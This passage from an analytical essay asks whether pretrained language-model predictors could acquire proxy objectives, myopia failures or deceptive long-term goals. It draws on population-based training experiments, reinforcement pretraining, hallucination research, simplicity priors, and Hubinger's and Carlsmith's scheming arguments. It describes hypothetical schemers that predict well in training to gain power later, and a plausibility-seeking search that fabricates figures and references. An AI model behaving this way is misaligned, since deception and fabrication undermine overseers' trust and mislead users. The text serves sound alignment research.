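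Plain gradient descent passes the test because its update for the second prediction depends only on the error in y₂ on that step, so it pulls the prediction towards 0. The smaller error in y₁ comes one step later, and no term in the gradient connects it to the earlier prediction of y₂. In terms of the three losses, plain gradient descent holds the influence constant.

Population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, often fails. Learners are ranked by their error on the last step before each comparison. A learner that has drifted above 0.5 for y₂ may then have an unusually low error, so it is copied, along with the weights that produced the drift. Failures were more common with large populations, which contain more outliers, and with frequent comparisons, which give more chances for such a learner to be copied.

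The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. The reward depends on its present action and on what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero so that only the immediate reward counted, which means the agent should learn to defect. It did under a plain policy-gradient method, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

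It did this even when it compared the agents after every single step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation also contributes. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, and it earns 0, while an agent that keeps defecting earns −1/2. A method that copies high scorers will therefore tend to copy cooperators, even though cooperating never increases the immediate reward.

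This correlation can be enough to produce cooperation without any selection between agents, as runs of Q-learning with a discount of zero showed. The algorithm tracks each action's average reward and usually takes the action with the higher average. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But agents tend to repeat their actions. If cooperation always followed cooperation and defection always followed defection, cooperating would average 0 and defecting −1/2, so the algorithm would usually cooperate. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

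The effect is real but fragile. In the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, only 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The researchers also had to give each agent an invented memory of defecting and losing 1/2, and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect far-sighted behaviour to arise by accident.

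One remedy, called context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, a different one benefits. With it, the results of both tests were almost the same as with plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 agents compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also simulated a news site that recommends articles to ten types of user. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who like the articles return more often, so some drift in the audience was inevitable. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than plain training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was low. Krueger and colleagues conclude that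 only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive to change their audience. That is plausible, but drift itself can raise accuracy, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate how well a recommender predicts users' interests from how much it changes them. Context swapping didn't help here, perhaps because the simulated audiences soon became too different from one another.

### Why a finished language model is harder to test

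These experiments test learning algorithms, and it is much less clear how to run the same test on a language model that has finished pretraining. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023), a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that the tester must first communicate the goal to the model. The tester could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording.

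A further difficulty is that a language model may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because it is imitating people in its training data who cooperate. A commenter on the post sees no current way to distinguish the model's own behaviour from that of a character it is simulating. The post's author suggests tests far from anything in the training data, perhaps in an invented language. The model may also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

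The author prefers to fine-tune the model in the game by rewarding only the present step, and would treat persistent cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. That inference seems too strong, because Q-learning agents with no knowledge of the world sometimes cooperated as a result of how they averaged their rewards. A tester would first have to show that the fine-tuning method reliably teaches a simple agent to defect, and even then imitation could explain some cooperation.

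### Text that earlier models wrote

A model trained on a recent web crawl learns partly from text that earlier models wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

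This usually corresponds to the second loss rather than the third. The earlier model influenced the corpus, but the new model is trained on that corpus as a fixed dataset. Nobody adjusts the earlier model's weights to reward it for making the new corpus easier to predict. Over generations, the process could settle on patterns that reproduce themselves, and which patterns might depend on where it started, as with the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.99. But gradient descent wouldn't reward any model for choosing among them.

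In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured one link in such a loop, the effect of text about AI on the behavior of models trained on it. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened these effects but didn't remove them. They didn't follow the loop through several generations, and the effect can occur without any model trying to influence its successors.

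Model-written text also weakens the argument for consequence-blindness because a model might infer that a system much like itself wrote the page it is reading. The right prediction then depends on what the model itself would write, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says it is unclear what the model should output. The model's prediction still can't alter the page, but an optimizer that reasoned from the correlation between the two might choose its prediction as if it could. Selection in the prisoner's dilemma similarly favours cooperation without any causal benefit on the present step.

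### Choosing between versions

Companies train many versions of a model and release the ones that do best. If they compare versions by how users respond over several weeks, they favour any version whose influence on users improves its score, much as population-based training does. This doesn't happen if they compare versions by their loss on old text.

Carlsmith thinks outer loops of this kind, including the looser selection that happens when researchers try out training methods and keep the ones that work, are usually far weaker than gradient descent. Choosing the best of 20 versions supplies at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of selection, whereas a training run makes a huge number of small updates. The 2020 experiments show selection overcoming a gradient that points the other way, but the learner in the supervised test only had to move a single number past 0.5. Steering millions of users through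 conversation would take a much more complex mechanism. Selection between a few versions is unlikely to produce such a mechanism, though it could favour one that something else had already produced.

### Reinforcement learning as pretraining

Some newer methods replace the ordinary loss with a reward during pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token of a fixed text. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each chosen position, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

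Training started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. On the hardest tokens, the trained model predicted correctly 23.75% of the time. The original model was correct 20.43% of the time when it predicted directly but only 1.41% when it reasoned first, so it had to learn how to reason about text rather than problems.

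Unlike the next-token loss, this reward trains the model to name the most likely token instead of giving accurate probabilities. Suppose again that "mat" follows a phrase 80% of the time and "rug" 20%. A model that always answers "mat" earns 0.8 on average, while one that answers in proportion to the true frequencies earns 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The reward is therefore not strictly proper. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes the related criticism that text usually has many valid continuations, so matching the one in the corpus is only a proxy for good reasoning.

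Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, keep the logarithmic score. The model writes a thought c, and its reward is

r(c) = ln p(x | context, c) − ln p̄(x | context),

where x is the true next token and p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of x from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3 = 1.10. On average, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy that the thought brings. It might seem that a model could earn more by making its unaided predictions worse. But the method compares several thoughts in the same context, and p̄ is the same for all of them, so it cancels out.

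A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.0% on mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 30.9% after further ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. *LoopRPT* (2026) extends reinforcement pretraining to models that reason by repeatedly updating an internal state instead of writing out their reasoning.

In the written versions, the thought is an output, and training rewards its consequences. It is as if g₂ could read what g₁ wrote and g₁ got credit for helping, so hiding the ninth Fibonacci number in a message would now be a good strategy. The episode covers only the thought and the prediction that follows it, because the true token still comes from a fixed corpus. These methods therefore reward a model for influencing its own later computation but not for influencing the world. An optimizer they produced would have good reason to search for useful thoughts, but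 the most direct aim for it to learn would still be accuracy.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) move further from the fixed-data case in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens and have the new model write the next chunk. An older, fine-tuned model then judges the original chunk, a rewritten version and the new model's attempts for quality, safety or factual accuracy, and training favours the one it rates highest. Early on, this is usually the original or the rewrite, but as the new model improves, its attempts start to win. In tests on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, judges preferred its writing to that of an ordinarily pretrained model up to 86.3% of the time.

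Here the true continuation no longer determines the right answer. If the text so far is unsafe, the researchers want the model to steer it in a safer direction, and they reward it for doing so. The model might also learn to steer away from subjects on which it makes mistakes, because a judge of factual accuracy would prefer a dull, correct chunk to an ambitious one with errors. In the example with z₁ and z₂, training would now reward choosing the easy case. Training still doesn't reward effects after the 128th token, and human readers' reactions play no part. But the judge typically comes from an earlier round of the same process, so each model can become part of the environment that trains the next.

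## Proxies tied to the data

An optimizer inside a predictor might aim at something easier to judge than accuracy. It could prefer continuations that are grammatical, sound plausible, continue a pattern or repeat earlier text. These traits usually accompany accuracy, since people mostly write grammatical, plausible text and often repeat themselves. But when the correct continuation is unusual, an optimizer with one of these aims could favor a wrong one.

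### How a stand-in could become the aim

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues used the term pseudo-alignment for an inner objective that agrees with the training objective on past training data but not in general. They describe three kinds and illustrate them with a cleaning robot.

In proxy alignment, the robot aims at something correlated with clean floors. A robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean well, but given the chance it will scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that aims to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will also clean well, but if it finds a potted plant, it will vacuum up the soil. An optimizer for grammatical text would predict most writing fairly well, but it would correct the mistakes when predicting a transcript of a toddler talking.

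In approximate alignment, the network can't represent the training objective exactly, so it aims at something close to it. For example, a predictor might judge how well a continuation fits a compressed summary of the text, and so treat two texts alike even when they differ in one important word.

Suboptimality alignment depends on a mistake. A robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists might clean because it wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it would stop once it corrected that error. A search inside a predictor might aim at text that readers find convincing, but have only one method of producing it, writing what people usually write. It would predict well until it found something more convincing than human prose.

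Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce a proxy. The first is that pursuing a proxy takes less computation. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without calculating the effect on its chances of having children twenty years later. Similarly, checking that a sentence sounds right takes less computation than working out whether the events in it would happen. The second reason is that gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts already do. A search that aims at a proxy has to represent how its options affect the proxy, while one that aims at accuracy may also have to represent how the proxy relates to accuracy, so it has more parts and may develop later.

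A predictive model outputs its probabilities before it sees the next token, so a search inside it can't compare its options with the right answer. The search has to score them by some estimate based on the text so far, as the small sequence models did when they fitted a matrix to earlier elements. This means even a search that aims at accuracy relies on a proxy, and it matters whether that proxy still tracks accuracy when the input changes.

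### Whether better prediction removes proxies

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues argued that real prediction would replace proxies because it scores better, but the difference in score can be tiny. In the earlier example, a model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.9 when the true frequency was 0.8 lost an extra 0.044 nats. If that context accounts for one token in ten thousand, the bias adds only 0.0000044 nats to the average loss. GPT-2's reduced accuracy on current tokens in favor of later ones added about 0.02 nats, which was already small but is more than 4,000 times as large. The extra loss also shrinks roughly with the square of the error, so a model that gives 0.81 instead of 0.80 loses only about 0.0003 nats even in that context.

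Larger biases can go unnoticed in the same way. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures how far irrelevant details in a physics problem lower the log-probability of the right answer, and counts a model as sensitive if the drop reaches 0.5 nats. A drop of that size cuts the answer's probability by 39%. If it affected one token in ten thousand, it would add 0.00005 nats to the average loss.

Training can still correct the bias slowly despite this dilution, unless the correction interferes with something more common or the network lacks the capacity for it. Whenever the context appears, the gradient pushes the probability of "mat" back towards 0.8, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain that context a billion times.

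It is harder to say what training would change to make the correction. It could lower the probability of "mat" in this one context and leave the search's criterion as it was, which would add an exception to the proxy without removing it. Replacing the criterion reduces the loss more when the proxy errs in many unrelated contexts. A thousand contexts like this one would add 0.0044 nats to the loss in total, and a better criterion could remove all of that at once. So the argument of Hubinger and colleagues works well against a crude proxy like grammaticality, which fails on every misspelt forum post. It is much weaker against a proxy that fails only on rare kinds of text, and it does not apply to one that fails only on inputs missing from the corpus.

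### A proxy, a habit or a good guess about people

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the name of his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed a few words in each of 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In the new version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

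They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Of their errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar pattern with 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions, where models confidently gave remembered solutions that no longer fitted.

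Such a mistake has at least three possible explanations. The network may search for the answer that most resembles a riddle's answer, which would be a proxy objective. It may have a stored link from a familiar opening to a familiar ending, which would be a habit with no objective behind it. Or it may be accurately predicting people who would get the question wrong.

Researchers can test whether a model's errors are accurate predictions of mistaken people by comparing them with people's errors. Fascendini and colleagues gave the same items to 100 adults, who got 80.5% of the altered riddles right and 50.5% of the real ones. The models were therefore not reproducing the mistakes these people make. But a model trained on web pages is predicting web pages, and a page that opens like the riddle nearly always contains the riddle, so the errors could still be accurate predictions. In a cleaner experiment,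 researchers would train a small model on artificial text and set how often each kind of writer in it makes the mistake. An accurate predictor would match those rates, making fewer mistakes when the writer was careful. A habit or a proxy would push the model's error rates away from the rates in the text.

Telling a habit from a proxy objective requires a test that offers a new way to reach the supposed aim, like the potted plant for the robot that wants dust. An optimizer for riddle-like answers should use a kind of trick absent from training, and get better at it with more room to search, while a stored link would do neither. Fascendini and colleagues didn't run this test, but some of their evidence points to habit. The more completely a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on that riddle (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the worse it did on the altered version (0.76).

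*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) leaves the same question open for linguistics puzzles, where three leading models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the altered puzzle they were given. It suggests rewording the puzzles, writing new ones in extinct languages, and tracing which parts of the input produced the answer. These tests would help distinguish memory from a more general tendency to complete patterns, but neither requires the model to have an objective.

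### Copying and repetition loops

Induction heads, which copy earlier text, are a good example of a habit. Copying lowers the loss because names and phrases recur, and a head can copy without comparing or scoring alternatives.

Language models also sometimes get stuck writing the same sentence again and again. A predictor that aimed only at accuracy could do this too, so the behavior doesn't show that repetition is the goal. Suppose that one document in a thousand is a loop, such as a broken web page, which repeats its last sentence 99% of the time, while ordinary documents do so 1% of the time. Each repetition multiplies the odds that the document is a loop by 99. The probability of another repetition is about 10% after one repeat, 90% after two and 99% after three. These probabilities are right when the model is predicting someone else's text. When the model is writing, a chance repetition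 in its own output counts as evidence that the document is a loop, which makes further repetition more likely.

A loop on its own is very weak evidence that a model contains an optimizer for repetition. A story in which a wizard must say a spell exactly three times would help to separate the explanations. After the third time, an accurate predictor should predict something else, while a simple copying habit would make a fourth more likely. An optimizer for repetition would affect the story earlier, by choosing a spell that was easy to repeat or by steering the story towards a longer chant.

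### Errors that follow common text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so the same decoding procedure works for any message. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was still much better at decoding probable sentences than improbable ones. They made very improbable text by taking sentences from a news site, swapping some words for unlikely ones, and shuffling the result. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It also counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears more often in text.

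Some of the wrong answers were fluent sentences. With a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer online than a shift of 13, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

This looks like a preference for plausible text over correct text, but McCoy and colleagues point out that any statistical predictor should lean this way when it is unsure. By Bayes' rule,

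P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Here P(output) is how common a sentence is in general, and P(input | output) is how well that sentence explains the cipher. Suppose that, after an imperfect reading of the letters, the right sentence explains the cipher 10 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common. The odds are then 10 to 1 against the right sentence. People rarely encipher shuffled words, so a predictor that gives more probability to ordinary sentences has a lower loss on real text.

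A plausibility objective would give the evidence too little weight, and varying the evidence could reveal this. Suppose the right sentence starts at odds of 100 to 1 against but explains the cipher 1,000 times better. An accurate predictor should then favour it by 10 to 1, while a search that used only the square root of the evidence would still be about 3 to 1 against it. The published accuracy figures don't show how strong the network estimated the evidence to be, so they can't settle which is happening.

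In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) isolated the other factor, the preference that remains when there is no evidence. They gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked for the shift. Random strings fit all 26 shifts equally well, yet each model consistently preferred some shifts. Such a preference could be accurate, since some shifts are far more common than others. But the preferences differed between models, so they are probably partly quirks of each model, unless the differences come from the models' training texts.

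Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than older models on rare tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens on these than on ordinary acronyms.

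One explanation McCoy and colleagues offer is that o1 considers several lines of reasoning and chooses partly by how probable their answers look. Plausibility would then be part of the criterion of a real search, which comes close to a proxy objective. Their other explanation, that ordinary text generation favours common words at every step, requires no search. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so they could only count its tokens.

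### Why accurate predictors produce falsehoods

The model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors follow from fitting a model to the distribution of text, even if every statement in the training data is true.

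After the words "was born on", a web page nearly always gives a date. A predictor with no information about the person does best by spreading its probability evenly over 365 days, for a loss of ln 365 = 5.90 nats. A date sampled from it then has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. A model that put most of its probability on "I don't know" would produce fewer false statements but have a higher loss.

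The general result links writing true statements to recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If this classifier is wrong at a rate c, the model's own rate of false statements is at least

2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

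For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements account for. Training on the next-token loss tends to shrink δ, because if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss. When both terms are small, a classifier error rate of 10% means the model must produce falsehoods almost 20% of the time.

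For facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic ones like arithmetic. Invented references to well-known books are therefore a better place than birthdays to look for a proxy or a bad habit, though a network with too little capacity would make some of these errors even without either.

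Later testing can cause the guessing to persist. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model selected for high scores should guess no matter how unsure it is. They propose announcing a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and guessing would raise the expected score only if the model were more than 90% confident.

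### Whether the errors are fading

Current models make fewer of these errors, but progress varies by model and by task. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero on its test of difficult facts, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on a harder version from October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 54. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't give a right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time and otherwise mostly declines to answer.

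Knowing more doesn't guarantee this restraint. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 69% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations users had flagged for such errors.

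Invented software packages have been more persistent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected almost 200,000 coding answers from five recent models and checked the packages they named against the official registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. There were 104 names that all five models invented. This overlap suggests a shared cause, such as programmers' naming conventions. It is equally consistent with an uncertain predictor and with a search for plausible names.

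The wording of a question can also lead a model to state a falsehood it could have avoided. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models invented meanings for non-existent terms 33.4% of the time, but when asked directly whether the terms existed, they wrongly said yes only 16.2% of the time. In ordinary text, a question about what a word means is usually followed by a definition, so the models may have followed that pattern even when they could tell that the term didn't exist.

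These results mostly come from fine-tuned models. Better scores could mean that a model knows more, has learned to decline, or has a better inner criterion, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### A strong search for plausible text

A powerful optimizer for plausibility could write very strange text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, yet almost every real run has roughly 60 heads. Searching for the most probable text would produce "heads" a hundred times, whereas an optimizer for accuracy would give heads a probability of 0.6 at each flip.

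Models tend to converge on typical answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of 20 categories. On average, 69% of models gave the most common answer, compared with 36% of people. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees but 31% of people's. This is consistent with models picking the most likely answer instead of matching how often people give each one. But the models' most common answer matched people's in only five of the 14 categories with full data on people, so models are not simply choosing the answer people give most often.

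On unfamiliar input, the two aims could lead to very different answers. Suppose a scientist runs a new experiment whose results contradict the textbooks, then gives a model the measurements and asks it to write up the results. An accuracy-seeker would predict what someone with those measurements would write. It would probably report the surprising result, perhaps with a paragraph blaming the equipment, and it might include mistakes such a writer would make. If the scientist added that a second laboratory had found the same thing, the accuracy-seeker's predictions would move further from the textbooks.

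An optimizer for plausibility would tend to report the textbook result, since such papers usually do. A mere habit might do the same, but it would probably leave numbers that clashed with the measurements, which a reader could notice. A strong search would adjust the figures and invent references in the right format so that nothing seemed out of place. More search would make the write-up more convincing but no more faithful to the experiment.

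## Which objectives are simplest to encode

When two objectives lead to the same predictions on the whole corpus, the inductive bias of training determines which one the optimizer ends up with. Researchers most often discuss a bias towards simple solutions. Under that bias, the result could depend on whether "predict this text accurately" takes fewer bits to write down than "make as many paperclips as possible".

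### A prior that halves with every bit

The description length of an objective h, written L(h), is the number of bits it takes to specify h. A simplicity prior gives each objective a weight proportional to

2⁻ᴸ⁽ʰ⁾,

so every extra bit halves the weight. An objective that is 20 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 2²⁰ to 1 against, or about a million to one. To see where such weights could come from, imagine writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 30-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻³⁰ and a particular 50-bit program with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, a million times less often.

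Data then shifts the odds. For an ideal Bayesian learner that has read N tokens, the odds of objective A against objective B are

2^(L(B) − L(A)) × e^(N(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))),

where ℓ is the average loss, in nats, that each objective leads to. The second factor soon swamps the first. The proxy that overrates "mat" in one rare context adds only 0.0000044 nats to the average loss. Over ten trillion tokens that comes to 44 million nats, or about 63 million bits, and no plausible saving in the length of a goal could make up for it. Real networks correct such errors less reliably than an ideal learner would. Still, a simplicity prior matters mainly for objectives that fit the training text equally well, such as accuracy for its own sake and accuracy as a means to power.

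Description length also depends on the language of the description. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a translator program, so lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of the translator. Theorists often ignore this constant. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when that is safe, and his doubt seems justified for this problem. A translator of only a few hundred bits could reverse a 20-bit difference between two goals. More data would normally make the constant unimportant, but not for goals that fit all the data equally well.

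### Prediction as a cheap goal

Hubinger and colleagues measure the length of a goal given a good world model. Every network with a very low loss needs such a model, whatever its goal, so goals differ only in how long it takes to specify what to do with the model's knowledge. They think this specification is almost trivial for a predictor, because nearly all the difficulty of predicting the next token lies in modelling the world. "Satisfy human preferences" is much longer, since a complete list of physical facts still leaves open how to get from those facts to what people prefer.

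The length of the training goal matters because a deceptive model doesn't have to store it and can store a shorter long-term goal instead. Suppose, for illustration, that human preferences took 500 bits to specify and a paperclip goal took 30. A model trained to satisfy human preferences would save 470 bits by being deceptive. If the training goal were prediction and also took 30 bits, deception would save nothing. Hubinger and colleagues think the prediction goal is about as short as the shortest long-term goals, so they expect predictors to be easier to make safe than most other systems.

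Carlsmith is puzzled by the claim that next-token error is importantly simpler than reward on the episode. The training process calculates both. One possible answer is that a network needs a concept of training to aim at reward, but not to aim at matching the next token. That would make prediction an easier goal to learn early on, though not necessarily shorter to encode once the network has both concepts.

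The goal of prediction also has to include a camera, and specifying one takes bits. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a general inductor probably takes the fewest bits, because it stores no particular camera. Restricting it to physical cameras, so that it ignores simulated sources, would take extra bits.

Training may remove the general inductor's saving. Suppose the true camera takes 60 bits to describe. An inductor that starts afresh on each text gives this camera a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, so it could lose up to 60 bits (42 nats) per text while working out what it is reading. That is only about 0.005 nats per token for a text of 8,000 tokens, but the loss recurs with each text, so the total over a whole corpus would far exceed the 60 bits saved. Training would then favour storing what the inductor would otherwise have to infer each time. However, the stored knowledge wouldn't rule out a simulation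 that reproduces the training text exactly.

Deception offers another simple way to specify the camera. A power-seeking model needs no stored rule for unfamiliar cases, because it can work out which continuation would gain it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" could be the best compression of a camera that looks sensible in training. But the power-seeker's own goal also needs a camera, so the comparison is between the lengths of two camera specifications. If a camera on websites takes 40 bits to specify and one that counts paperclips takes 60, the prior favours the predictor by about a million to one. If the lengths are swapped, it favours the power-seeker by the same factor.

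Nobody has measured the length of either description. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data as simply as possible, so that an accurate description of the collection process is short. Alternatively, developers could train a separate model to turn facts about the world into data, which would leave the main predictor with a simpler target.

### Learning proxies first or settling on the shortest goal

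A simplicity prior ignores the order in which a network learns things. Hubinger's 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, therefore considers two extremes. When path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each learned first. When it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution.

There is some evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times on the same data and found that some of the models generalised alike while others generalised completely differently. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings also sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. Hubinger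 leaned slightly towards low path dependence but expected the truth to lie between the extremes.

If path dependence is high, the total length of a goal matters less than how much each small change lowers the loss. In Hubinger's account, a model starts with rough proxies while its knowledge of the world grows quickly. Eventually that knowledge captures what training rewards more accurately than the proxies do. Gradient descent could close this gap by perfecting the proxies one at a time, or by replacing them with a pointer to the training goal. It could also extend the proxies into long-term goals, which the model would then pursue by doing well in training. Hubinger thought this last change was the easiest, because the model already has the planning ability it requires.

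Prediction is a partial exception. Because the goal is so simple, a model could come to aim at it accurately before learning that it is in training, and deception would then bring no further improvement. Understanding its own situation also helps a model less in pretraining than when it acts in the world. In the discussion below the talk, Hubinger put the chance of deceptively aligned models at about 80% if transformative AI first came from reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 30% if it first came from language modelling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

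In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk doubted that extending a goal to the long term is a small change. The model would need a concept of the long term and a planner that could handle it, and some proxies make sense only at a particular time, such as starting to finish a task near its deadline. This objection seems especially strong for language models, because it is hard to say what the long-term version of "fits this author's style" would be, unless it means filling the world with such text. Kirk also doubted that the gap between the model's goals and its knowledge would arise. If a concept in the world model improves because the model is using it as a target, goals and knowledge should improve together.

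For the case where path dependence is low, Hubinger treats a model as a world model, a search procedure and an objective. He assumes that the first two are equally long for every kind of model, so he compares only the shortest objective of each kind. A more complicated training goal lengthens an honest model's objective but not a deceptive one's, so if the goal is complicated enough, the deceptive model is simpler. He measures in bits how far "underwater" the honest models are. A modest change to training might close a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 bits could require a fundamental redesign.

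Kirk's comment identifies a weak point in this calculation. To do well in training, a deceptive model must represent the training goal in its world model. An honest model with the same world model could have an objective that just refers to that representation. The comparison is then between a reference to the training goal and a reference to something like paperclips, and a complicated goal may be no harder to refer to than a simple one.

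### Counting goals

*Scheming AIs* calls a model a schemer if it does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Applied to a predictor, the counting argument for expecting schemers goes as follows:

1. Only a few goals, close to accurate prediction, lead directly to accurate predictions.
2. Almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, could lead a model to predict accurately for now in order to pursue that goal later.
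3. So among models with a low loss there are many more schemers than honest predictors.
4. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith has doubts about inferring that a kind of model is more probable because there are more models of that kind. That inference treats every individual model as equally likely, but training may prefer one whole kind of model to another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob prefers, the count is only weak evidence about where he ate.

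Counting goals also ignores how strongly training can select among them. Carlsmith points out that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every honest one, 100 steps of gradient descent could make up for it if each step halved the candidates, and a large run may take over a million steps. This works only if schemers differ from honest models in some way that affects training. Their predictions are the same, but the extra computation that scheming requires might be such a difference.

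Carlsmith keeps what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that so many goals could lead to scheming that the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that the argument is unprincipled. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, but this estimate is for a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation and has been fine-tuned on varied real-world tasks, not for pretraining alone.

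In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject altogether the step from counting possibilities to estimating their probability. They use the same form of argument to reach a false conclusion. A network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples could fit them all and still give any answers to the other 100 million or so problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from those that fit the examples would get about 5,000 of the rest right, or 0.005%. If the argument worked, networks would memorise the examples and fail on almost everything else, but real networks generalise.

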